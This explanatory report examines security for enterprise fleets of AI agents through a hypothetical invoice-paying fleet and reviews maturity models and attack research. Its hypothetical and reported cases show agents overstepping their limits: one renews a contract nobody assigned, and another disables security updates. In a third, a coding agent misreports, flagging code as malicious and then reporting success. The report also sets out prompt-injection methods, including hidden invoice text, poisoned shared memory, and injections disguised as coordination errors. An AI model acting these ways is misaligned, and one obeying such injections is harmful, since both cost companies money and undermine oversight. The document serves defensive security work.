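# Securing fleets of AI agents in companies, and how the controls should change as the agents mature

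## What does a company have to secure when it runs many AI agents?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools to complete a task. For example, an agent asked about an overdue invoice can look it up, pay it and update the accounts, whereas a chatbot drafts a reply. Companies that started with one assistant now run several agents, which hold credentials for business systems and pass work to one another. A company's fleet is all the agents it runs, whether or not they work together. Securing the fleet means limiting what each agent can access and do, and keeping the ability to stop it. The company needs to revisit these limits as the models improve and it gives the agents more work.

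A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, its context, its tools and the environment in which actions run. A tool is a function the harness offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. The harness gives the model the task and a list of tools, and the model produces text that requests one of them. The harness then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defined an agent in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

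OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns corporate security chiefs that a harness provides no isolation of its own. Whether an agent can access the rest of the machine depends on the environment around the harness.

When agents share a job, a coordinator agent splits the task and assigns the parts to sub-agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

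### A fleet that pays invoices

A hypothetical manufacturer receives its supplier invoices by email and runs five agents to process them. The coordinator watches for new mail and gives each message to the reader, which opens it and turns the invoice into a record containing the supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account, due date and a description of the goods. The reader returns the record to the coordinator, which passes it to the checker. The checker fetches the purchase order and the company's file on the supplier, compares them with the invoice, and reports a match or a discrepancy. Discrepancies go to a clerk in the finance department. If there is a match, the coordinator instructs the payer, which may pay up to 10,000 euros at a time through the bank's payment interface. The clerk handles larger payments. Finally, the ledger agent records the payment in the accounts.

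| Agent | Can read | Can change | Text from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Records and reports from the other agents | Which agent does what | Second hand, in the reader's records |
| Reader | Supplier mailbox and attachments | Nothing | Directly, in every message |
| Checker | Purchase orders, supplier files | Nothing | Second hand, and in any field that suppliers fill in themselves |
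| Payer | Payment instructions, account balance, payment history | The bank balance, by up to 10,000 euros a payment | Second hand, in payment references; also the bank's replies |
| Ledger agent | Completed payments, accounts | Entries in the accounts | Second hand, in descriptions of goods |

Outside text enters mainly through the reader agent, and anyone who knows the company's invoice address can write to it. The description of the goods is still in the supplier's wording when it reaches the ledger agent, the last in the chain. How an attack can travel along that path from one agent to the next is a separate problem. The last column also includes replies from tools, because OpenAI says that these and retrieved documents can shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions.

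### Neither a clerk nor a script

Managing the payment agent like a fast clerk or a slightly clever script doesn't quite work, as an OpenAI example very close to this fleet shows. An invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the price within the payment limit, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

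An employee who came across the lapsing subscription would usually recognise renewal as a new commitment and take it to a manager, though employees also sometimes pay for things they shouldn't. Conventional software would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may treat renewal as a step towards its existing goal and go ahead. A company therefore can't assume, as it might with employees, that an agent will stop and ask when it meets an unusual case.

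This hypothetical case involves no attacker. The agent acts as it does because the action helps with its task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives a similar example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause reboots. CNAS, a Washington think tank, makes the general point that an organisation trusts ordinary software to execute instructions someone wrote in advance, but with an agent, it must also trust the system's judgment.

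The payer's 10,000-euro limit does not prevent this error, because it restricts how much the agent pays, not what the payment is for. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

### Prompt injection

The renewal goes wrong by accident, but an attacker can also cause failures on purpose through prompt injection. The attacker puts text in material the agent reads, and the model takes it as an instruction. Suppose someone sends an invoice and writes on it, in white type on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and that the invoice should count as matched. The harness places that line in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions, and the model may act on it. The sender doesn't have to break into any system. As the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) pointed out to NIST,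 a malicious instruction in an outside document or email is enough.

The software can't simply mark the invoice as data and the company's instructions as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. The cure for SQL injection is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the user's input separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. This works because a database engine distinguishes commands from stored data.

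A language model processes the company's instruction and the supplier's small print as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token from the ones so far. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, wrap outside text in markers, or run a detector over incoming mail. These measures make attacks harder, but according to David C, they all add a distinction between instructions and other text that the underlying technology does not make. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest measure, because an attacker can always reword.

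A defence that makes prompt injection harder protects a company less than it seems to when the attacker can keep trying. Suppose it stops 99 injections out of 100, and a fraudster sends 100 differently worded invoices. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

David C thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way developers mitigated SQL injection. His argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates the two kinds of text. Either way, a company deploying agents now should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can achieve. He passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger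 who emails the manufacturer may not query purchase orders or move money, so neither may the agent that reads the email, which is why the reader in the table can change nothing.

The rule is harder to apply later in the workflow. Taken literally, it would stop the payer agent from making payments, because the payment reference came from a supplier's email. One solution is to let only fixed fields, such as numbers, dates and amounts, pass from the reader agent to the payer, so that no sentences from outside reach it. This blocks hidden instructions but not false information. A fraudster's account number can be correctly formatted, so something other than the reader has to compare it with the one on file.

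### Four older ideas

Computer security engineers have long assumed that components will misbehave and tried to limit the damage. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that engineers still use. The two that matter most for fleets of AI agents are least privilege and complete mediation. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* define least privilege as operating "with the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done", and complete mediation as checking every access to every object for authority.

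Under least privilege, the agent that compares invoices gets no access to the bank. Complete mediation requires checking permissions on every request, and companies can easily neglect it because checking once takes less work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this common mistake with a hypothetical customer-support agent whose permissions the system evaluates only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on its stored permissions, the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check on each request, then moves on to the neighbouring agents for billing and refunds.

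A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for their own purpose. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which contained the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information. The compiler was acting on both the customer's authority and its own, and nothing in the request showed which one applied.

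When the paying agent acts on an invoice, it is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler, because it uses the company's authority to carry out a request that came from a supplier. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Tymshare could have repaired its compiler, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" whose confusion nobody can fully engineer away.

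Under zero trust, the most recent of the four ideas, a company no longer assumes that a request is legitimate because it comes from inside its network. Each request must come with proof of who is making it and under what authority. In the invoice fleet, an instruction to pay isn't valid merely because the coordinator sent it. The coordinator should also present credentials and evidence that it has been delegated the authority to pay.

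All four ideas work best when someone can write down in advance what the job requires. A program that does one thing needs a short, stable list of permissions. An agent works out its steps as it goes, which is why the four ideas don't stop the subscription renewal. The payer needs the right to pay that vendor, the system checks the payment, and the request comes from an authenticated agent, but the company still ends up with a contract nobody wanted.

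### The payer at its worst

If no one can be sure what an agent will do, it helps to work out the worst it could do. OpenAI proposes three measures for this. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before a person or system independent of it must decide whether it may continue.

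The payer's reachable surface includes the payment instructions, the account balance, the payment history, the bank's payment interface and, through that interface, any account to which the bank will send money. Suppose the company's account holds 600,000 euros. The other two measures depend on the controls, which the table adds one at a time.

| Enforced controls | Blast radius | Maximum completed effect |
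|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses any single payment above 10,000 euros | Loss of 600,000 euros to a stranger, perhaps for good; disclosure of the payment history | 60 payments of 10,000 euros, which empty the account |
| Also: the bank pays only accounts on the supplier list, which no agent can edit | 600,000 euros sent to real suppliers in error, most of it recoverable with effort; unwanted commitments | The same 60 payments, to suppliers |
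| Also: after every 40,000 euros in total, the clerk must release further payments | 40,000 euros sent to suppliers in error; unwanted commitments | Four payments of 10,000 euros, or a contract that one payment renews |

The limit in the first row, 10,000 euros per payment, does not cap the total loss at 10,000 euros, though people mistake it for such a cap. The payer can keep making payments without anyone having to decide whether to allow the next one. A daily limit that resets at midnight has a milder form of the same defect. If the limit is 40,000 euros a day, the payer can send out 120,000 euros over a three-day weekend before anyone looks.

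If paying the renewal bill renews the contract in the last row, a first monthly instalment of 9,000 euros passes all three controls and commits the company to 324,000 euros over three years. Spending limits don't cap legal commitments, so those need their own approval rule.

An approval step also doesn't undo what an agent has already read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person can hold back a reply, but by then the agent has seen the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. The payer poses the same risk with the payment history, and the simplest fix is probably to remove its access to that history.

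### What the US consultation found

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked agent developers, companies that deploy agents, and security researchers how far the older principles apply to agents, with responses due by 9 March. (By October the centre was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) The questions covered five topics: threats to agents, practices that counter them, ways to assess a given system, ways to constrain and monitor the environments where agents act, and where government help and research should go. One question was whether some existing best practices might not suit agents. NIST limited the request to systems whose actions cause lasting changes outside the agent itself, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

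More than 930 organisations and individuals sent comments, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's digest of the filings, put the number of substantive comments at just over 80. In May, NIST published its own analysis, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, which hold back adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting to deal with agents satisfactorily.

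According to the Technology Policy Institute, most respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, asked NIST in their filings to add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Respondents ranked indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions arrive in outside material, as the leading threat. Several wanted at least one enforcement layer outside the model that works by fixed rules, and two cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic and Microsoft objected that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Docusign, which sells electronic signatures, described an agent that renews a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint, which is much the same failure as OpenAI's subscription case but with more money at stake.

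Some respondents put more emphasis on what is new about securing agents than on what carries over from earlier practice. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), written for the Computing Community Consortium, an organisation of computing researchers, calls the security of agents in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier challenges. These respondents disagree less with those who stressed continuity than the wording suggests, since hardly anyone proposed giving up least privilege.

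The agreement is limited evidence because it comes from people who chose to write in, many of whom sell agents or security products. The trade associations among them had an obvious interest in voluntary guidance built on frameworks their members already use. The agreement also reflects opinions about controls rather than tests of them. It gets some support from the six government agencies, which have no product to sell and also told organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks.

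The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out the payer, which can move the company's money. OpenAI is less cautious and would allow routine invoices without approval but require it for new commitments.

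## What does it mean for agents to be mature?

A company that starts with the six agencies' cautious advice and hopes to give its agents more work later needs a way to describe its progress. The usual word is maturity, which people use for at least five different things. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone allows it. Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's decision. Composition is whether agents work alone, under a coordinator, or across company borders. Governance maturity is how well a company can see, limit and stop the agents it runs. A track record is the evidence of how a particular agent has behaved in a particular task.

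### One fleet, five kinds of change

Suppose the invoice company switches the checker to a stronger model. The checker can now understand a scanned delivery note in Polish, and it may also find uses for its database access that its developers never considered. Its capability has grown, but its permissions haven't changed, and it still reports the same kinds of discrepancy to the clerk.

Autonomy changes if the clerk, who used to release every payment, lets the payer agent send payments of up to 10,000 euros without approval. The model and the bank interface stay the same. Composition changes if the company connects its coordinator to a large supplier's agent through A2A so that the two agents can settle disputed invoices. The spending limits stay the same, but the fleet now takes messages from an agent that the supplier runs.

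Governance can improve without any change to the agents. For example, an IT manager can list all five agents, write an owner's name beside each, and practise cutting off the payer's access to the bank. The track record can also grow while the payer's powers stay the same. After the payer processes, say, 4,000 invoices without a wrong payment, the company knows more about it.

Capability and track record are the hardest pair to separate. If the company replaces the payer's model after those 4,000 invoices, the track record still covers 4,000 invoices, but the old model handled all of them.

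Companies get into trouble when they treat one kind of maturity as a substitute for another. For example, they may be tempted to drop approvals after upgrading to a better model, even though the upgrade doesn't improve their ability to notice or stop a bad payment. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, the Reimagine 2026 report by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) bases autonomy on an agent's track record instead. It recommends starting with human approval, widening an agent's autonomy only once the agent has proved reliable, and keeping the option to narrow it again.

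### OWASP's tiers and levels

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, published the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model in its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. The model has one axis for what a company deploys and another for how well the company governs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a news report from the launch, lists six deployment tiers. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

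| Tier | Meaning | Example from invoice work |
|---|---|---|
| AT0, shadow AI | Staff use tools that the organisation doesn't know about or hasn't approved | A clerk pastes invoices into a private chatbot account |
| AT1, vendor embedded assistant | The vendor controls it fully | The accounting package suggests ledger entries |
| AT2, platform integrated | An AI platform works with the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | An assistant searches purchase orders |
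| AT3, citizen developer agent | A user sets up steps and prompts without writing code, and the agent acts on real data | The finance department builds its own invoice checker |
| AT4, code executing agent | The agent writes code and runs it with local or cloud privileges | An agent scripts its own reconciliation of the accounts |
| AT5, custom in-house agent | The company built it and controls its identity, tools and boundaries | The five-agent fleet |

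The magazine describes the axis as extending to multi-agent systems and to federated systems, in which agents from several organisations work together, but neither has its own tier among the six. Five agents that hand work to one another are therefore placed in the same tier, AT5, as a single agent, and so is an agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent.

The governance axis has four levels. At Level 0, the company doesn't recognise that agents bring risks beyond those of other AI, and it keeps few logs. At Level 1, it runs pilots without defining the agents' limits or when they must hand over to a person. At Level 2, it adds formal policies and a named owner and requires a person to decide on high-impact actions, but it monitors agents only periodically. At Level 3, it treats agents as critical infrastructure, monitors them in real time, can pause them with a kill switch, and writes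 its policies in a form that software can enforce.

A company finds the tier of each agent workflow and checks whether its governance is good enough for that tier. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security firm Pillar Security and one of the report's co-leads, presented this as a matrix in three colours. In green cells, governance matches the deployment. In yellow cells, the security and governance teams may lack full oversight. In red cells, the company has deployed an agent without the right level of governance, and Fogel told the audience not to operate there.

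To get out of a red cell, a company can invest in controls made for agents, or it can cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the company's existing controls are enough. For the invoice fleet, the first option might mean monitoring the payer live, and the second might mean having the clerk release every payment again.

The tiers on the deployment axis are numbered in order, but they don't all measure the same thing. AT0 is a failure of governance, AT4 is something an agent can do, and the other tiers mostly describe who built the agent and who controls it. If the manufacturer had bought the same five agents ready-made from an accounting vendor, they would probably be at AT1 instead of AT5, but a fraudulent invoice could cost just as much. The reader agent also gets the same tier as the payer agent, even though only the payer can empty the account and the reader can't change anything.

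### AWS's four scopes

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies agents by their agency and autonomy. Agency is the range of actions a system is allowed and able to take in its environment, and autonomy is how far it decides and acts without human intervention. Agency differs from a model's capability. A model may be able to draft a contract, but it has no agency to send one if the harness gives it no tool for sending. AWS recommends controlling agency with permissions and boundaries, and autonomy with oversight.

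AWS explains the matrix's four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 (no agency), a person asks the agent to find a free slot, the agent checks two calendars and suggests one, and the person books it. In Scope 2 (prescribed agency), the agent offers to send the invitation and does so once the person approves. In Scope 3 (supervised agency), a person makes the request, and the agent picks the slot and books it without asking for approval. In Scope 4 (full agency), the agent acts without a request. It reads another agent's summary of a meeting, sees that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and adds the session to their calendars.

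AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. The four scopes have no place for such an agent, because both properties rise together from none to limited, high and full. The reader in the invoice fleet is one example. It can't change anything, which suggests Scope 1, but it starts work whenever an email arrives, without a person asking, which AWS reserves for Scope 4.

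The same rule puts the fleet as a whole in Scope 4, because incoming mail sets it off. If the clerk instead pressed a button each morning to process the night's invoices, a person would be initiating the work and the fleet would drop to Scope 3, even though its permissions would be the same and the payer would still have access to the same 600,000 euros. The button would help a little, since the clerk could decline to press it after hearing of a problem, but it wouldn't stop a bad invoice in a batch the clerk had already started.

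Huang (2025) set out to add dimensions to the AWS model in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Engin and Hand (2025) argued more generally in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed risk tiers, autonomy levels and models of human oversight are increasingly insufficient on their own as AI systems turn into agents. The invoice fleet falls between the AWS scopes, which supports adding dimensions. But five separate scales with three settings each give 243 combinations, and hardly any company would write a policy for each. AWS has kept the four scopes, and Medgyessy (2026) used them in *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems With Design Principles and Prioritization Framework* to decide what to secure first in systems of several agents.

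### Five stages of identity

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a model in August 2026 that covers only agents' identities and credentials. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) begins with a customer-support agent that reads a ticket containing a planted instruction to look up another customer's details and put them in the reply. The agent complies, and its credential allows the lookup because it covers the entire customer table, though the job needs only one lookup. Someone took the credential from an existing role during a two-week pilot, and nobody narrowed it afterwards. Borah argues that although the injection starts the incident, the agent's permissions determine how much damage it does.

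| Stage | What the company has in place | Blast radius, as Borah rates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Untracked | No inventory; agents hold standing credentials with inherited permissions and no owner | Critical |
| 2. Discovered | A list of agent identities, which goes stale; nobody has assessed what each can reach | High |
| 3. Contextualized | An owner, a purpose and measured permissions for each identity; periodic reviews | Medium |
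| 4. Right-sized | Only the permissions the purpose needs; short-lived credentials; detection and revocation in real time | Low |
| 5. Governed | All of this happens automatically when someone creates an agent | Minimal |

Moving from Stage 1 to Stage 2 changes no permissions. Borah thinks most programmes stop there because discovery produces a count that rises every quarter and looks like progress, whereas the next stage means chasing other teams to find out who owns each agent and what it is for. He also warns about companies that claim to be at Stage 4 because they have moved their credentials into a secrets manager, a protected store for passwords and keys. This makes the credentials harder to steal, but a hijacked agent can still do just as much with them.

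Borah sets six requirements for any agent in production, and Stage 4 is the first stage that meets them all. Each agent needs its own unshared identity, an owner recorded from the day it is created, and permissions that someone has justified against its purpose. Its credential must expire sooner than the company would typically detect misuse, so a key valid for a year fails this requirement if detection takes three days. The company also needs a full log of what each identity did and a tested way to revoke its access within seconds.

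If a company reports only one number, Borah wants it to be how long a credential keeps working after it is compromised. For example, suppose the payer can send one payment a minute, and the only control is a limit of 10,000 euros per payment. A fraudster could take up to 100,000 euros if the company cuts the payer off after ten minutes, and could empty the account if the company takes an hour.

This number is hard to obtain. In Borah's own example, nobody stole a credential, so the clock would have to start when the agent read the ticket, and nobody noticed when that happened. The payer's case is similar, because a payment on a well-forged invoice looks like any other until the real supplier complains. A company can also measure revocation only for agents it knows about. A firm that times its five known agents and overlooks a sixth can still report a low figure, although Borah claims that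 this is impossible without current discovery.

The ratings in the last column also need some caution. Right-sizing removes permissions that an agent doesn't need, which eliminates nearly all the danger for the support agent. But the payer needs to move money, so even with a perfectly scoped credential it can empty the account if nobody detects the problem in time. Its blast radius therefore depends on the bank's limits as well as on the stage.

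### The fleet in all three models

To compare the verdicts, suppose the manufacturer's own developers built the fleet. Under a written policy, discrepancies and payments above 10,000 euros go to the clerk. Every agent has its own identity, an owner, a stated purpose and a measured list of permissions. Someone reviews the logs monthly. The payer's bank key is valid for a year.

| Model | What it measures | What it omits | The invoice fleet |
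|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Who built and controls an agent, and how well the company governs it | Capability, track record, the size of a possible loss; composition, in the six tiers listed at launch | AT5 at Level 2 |
| AWS | Agency and autonomy, on one combined scale | Capability, track record, the quality of the controls already in place | Scope 4, or Scope 3 if the clerk starts each batch |
| Borah | How well the company knows and limits each agent's access | Capability, autonomy, composition, harm within an agent's proper permissions | Stage 3 |

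In Borah's model, the fleet is in the middle of the range, and the obvious next step is to replace the year-long key. AWS puts the fleet in the highest scope, which calls for the heaviest controls, including continuous monitoring and automatic containment. OWASP's Level 2 allows periodic monitoring, but Fogel argued at the launch that agents work at machine speed and need monitoring that keeps pace. Monthly log reviews are too slow for that, so by that reasoning the fleet's governance has fallen behind its deployment.

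If the clerk goes back to releasing every payment and the bank enforces this, the possible loss probably falls more than with any other change discussed so far. The fleet moves close to AWS's Scope 2, although email still starts the work. In Borah's model it stays at Stage 3, because the key still lasts a year. It also stays at AT5 and Level 2 with OWASP, even though reducing autonomy is one of the two remedies OWASP recommends.

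Neither a stronger model in the payer nor 4,000 clean payments would change any of the three verdicts. To decide how its controls should change, a company has to track how capable its agents are separately from how much it knows about them.

### Reasons to use the models, and reasons for doubt

The people who wrote these models mostly defend them as aids to decision-making. Fogel said that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, and that their governance is still at the level they needed for AI copilots. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the OWASP project, worried about the "cognitive tax" of guidance that keeps growing and changing until busy teams can't use it. He would rather companies find their most advanced agents, pick out the riskiest workloads, and then either strengthen the controls or constrain the agents. He also thinks good governance speeds up adoption,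 and he called people "hiding and not doing AI" a vulnerability.

AWS describes its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* as "a mental model to classify use cases", and says on its security blog that the scopes help a company decide how rigorous the controls outside an agent need to be. A rough classification may be enough for that purpose. For example, a finance director who learns that the company's fleet of invoice agents is in Scope 4 has a reason to ask about monitoring, even if the fleet doesn't fit that scope well.

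The people behind all three models work for vendors. Fogel works for a security firm, AWS rents out the infrastructure agents run on, and Borah shapes product strategy at Akto, which sells guardrails, automated attack testing and tools for discovering agents. Their commercial interest may explain why the higher levels call for so much automated monitoring. It doesn't explain OWASP's other remedy, cutting an agent's permissions, because a company can do that without buying anything.

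Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these models against outcomes. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the new edition of the OWASP report ties nearly every category of agent risk to recorded vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports, whereas the previous year's edition listed plausible threats. This is good evidence that the threats exist, but validating the levels would require showing that companies at Level 3 suffer less harm than similar companies at Level 1.

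A company that watches its agents in real time will find incidents that a Level 0 company never notices, so simply counting incidents could make the better-governed company look less secure. A fairer comparison would be to plant the same test attack at companies on different levels and measure how far it gets and how soon anyone stops it.

The incident data also don't support reading OWASP's tiers as a ranking of risk. Among the projects in the report, the workflow platform n8n has the most security advisories, with 57, followed by the coding agent Claude Code with 22. A workflow platform seems closest to AT3 and a coding agent to AT4, both below AT5. Advisory counts are a poor measure of danger, though, because more people look for flaws in popular projects.

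Sotiropoulos's first step strictly requires a company to place only the agents it knows about, which it can do without a complete inventory. But it can't be sure which of its agents is the most advanced until it has looked for the others, and AT0 includes tools that nobody in charge knows about. Only 37 per cent of organisations have a policy for detecting shadow AI, according to IBM data that Help Net Security cites from the OWASP report. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, reports that 21 per cent have a real-time registry of their agents, but that figure is second-hand and deserves less weight.

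Counting the wrong things can also leave an inventory incomplete. *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), by the security company Snyk, used data from more than 500 early adopters of Snyk's own discovery product. It found that counting all the AI components in a system gave a footprint three times larger than counting models alone. Snyk profits from this finding, but the finding is plausible, because a list of models would show the invoice company only one entry if all five agents ran on the same model.

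Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, considers OWASP's model the clearest two-axis picture the field has published, but objects that it doesn't record who validated a claimed level. The manufacturer could call itself Level 3 because it has a kill switch, even if nobody has ever used it. Borah recommends a drill, because a company that has never revoked an agent's access doesn't know how long it takes. Having an outside observer at the drill would partly address Saleme's objection.

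Averages can hide a bad result even when every score is accurate. Borah warns against combining agents and employees in one figure. If a company had employee accounts at Stage 5 and agents at Stage 1, the average would be a respectable 3. Similarly, if a fleet had four agents at Stage 4 and a payer with access to the bank at Stage 1, its average would be 3.4.

### Where companies stand

Surveys suggest that many companies have more agent projects than they could assess carefully. The research firm Omdia asked 400 security leaders how many separate agent projects, workflows or deployments they were involved in. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* gives the figure as 22, or 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Each project can include many agents. If all 22 were the size of the five-agent invoice fleet, there would be 110 agents to identify and limit. Omdia belongs to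 TechTarget's parent group, and its analysts have business relationships with technology vendors.

OutSystems, which sells a software development platform, surveyed 1,879 IT leaders for a report in April 2026. According to *Governance Arrived Too Late for Agentic AI*, by the blogger elmerdata (2026), the survey found that 97 per cent of organisations were exploring agentic AI and 36 per cent governed it centrally. People often compare the 97 per cent with a figure of 12 per cent from the same research, but elmerdata objects that the 12 per cent refers to adoption of a platform, not governance. Even the gap between 97 and 36 probably overstates the problem, because a company that is only exploring agents may have none to govern yet.

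Reimagine 2026, a report by AWS, draws on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries over nine months. It also cites a survey of European businesses that AWS commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners. More than half used AI, 24 per cent had a documented approach to using it responsibly, and 10 per cent had a data governance strategy. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they are weak evidence about agents.

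The interviews are more useful for explaining why shadow AI persists. Markovic reports that some of the organisations still put work that takes days through reviews meant for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS describes the policy as "pushing it underground". Such a company could meet much of OWASP's description of Level 2, with formal policies and a named owner, while its approval process increases the number of AT0 tools.

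The Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a tree of three questions to sort its AI projects before they start: whether the project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. If each question has two answers, there are eight combinations, few enough for a bank to settle the controls in advance. The manufacturer would need to add a question about money, because the answers to these three would be the same for the payer as for an agent that answers suppliers' emails.

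## How does trouble spread from one agent to others, and what contains it?

The three maturity models barely cover composition (how agents are connected), but it determines how far a fault can spread. Four of the five invoice agents work from what the reader agent passes on, so one bad invoice can affect the whole fleet.

### Four routes through the invoice fleet

A fraudster can inject an instruction into the description of the goods, and it can travel inside messages to the ledger agent. A detector at the mailbox scans the text once, but it doesn't scan the internal messages that carry the instruction afterward.

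Agents also accept one another's reports because the reports come from inside the fleet. The coordinator can't open the supplier files, so it relies on the checker to tell it what they contain. If a supplier writes in one of its own fields that the purchase-order system is down, the checker may repeat this as a status report. The coordinator then sees what looks like another agent's report of a technical problem.

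Memory lets a fault outlast the task that caused it. Suppose the manufacturer's agents share a store of notes about suppliers, and a forged letter leads the coordinator to save a note that one supplier has a new bank account. Agents will retrieve that note for every later invoice from the supplier, so the fraudster doesn't need to write again.

Ordinary errors spread too. Suppose the reader mistakes a quotation for an invoice. The checker finds a purchase order for the same amount and reports a match, the payer sends the money, and the ledger agent books it. When the real invoice arrives, the payer finds an earlier payment of that size in its history and treats the invoice as routine. Each agent after the reader does its job on the record it receives, but makes the original error look better supported.

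### What happened when researchers tried it

A group of agents can be easier to hijack than its members. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for running agents together. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. A user asked the agents to look at a web page. The page led them to a program that would give an outsider control of the user's computer, and the attack succeeded if the agents ran it. The researchers tried each combination of settings ten times.

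The attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of runs, averaged across models, depending on the type of coordinator. (Simple averages of the paper's figures for each model are mostly higher, at about 49 to 77 per cent.) Ordinary prompt injections succeeded in at most 1 per cent of runs. The successful attack imitated the error messages that agents use to coordinate, so a sub-agent passed on the attacker's request as if it were a fact about the task. Triedman and colleagues call these sub-agents confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler.

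One agent's refusal didn't protect the group. GPT-4o never ran the malicious program when a user asked it to directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of the web attacks. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it. It then reported success to the coordinator, which told the agent to run the code.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, ran 14 kinds of attack, with 50 variants of each, against six agents that analyse financial documents. Instructions hidden in tool results succeeded 43 per cent of the time, instructions passed from one agent to another 31 per cent, and attacks on the coordinator's decisions, such as which agent gets a task, 28 per cent. For each attack, the paper reports the highest success rate among the three models it tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B).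 These 2024 models are long out of date, so the percentages don't show how often the attacks would succeed against current ones.

Injections don't always spread. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group chat in which one agent revealed a secret and the two others didn't repeat it. Against a coordinator with sub-agents connected through A2A, an injection failed in all five attempts. When the attacker repeated the same message up to 15 times, it succeeded in three of five. These trials are too small to be reassuring, because an injection with a true success rate of 31 per cent would still fail five times in a row about 16 per cent of the time. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found that connecting agents increased the risk from injection and reversed some of the safety trends seen in single agents.

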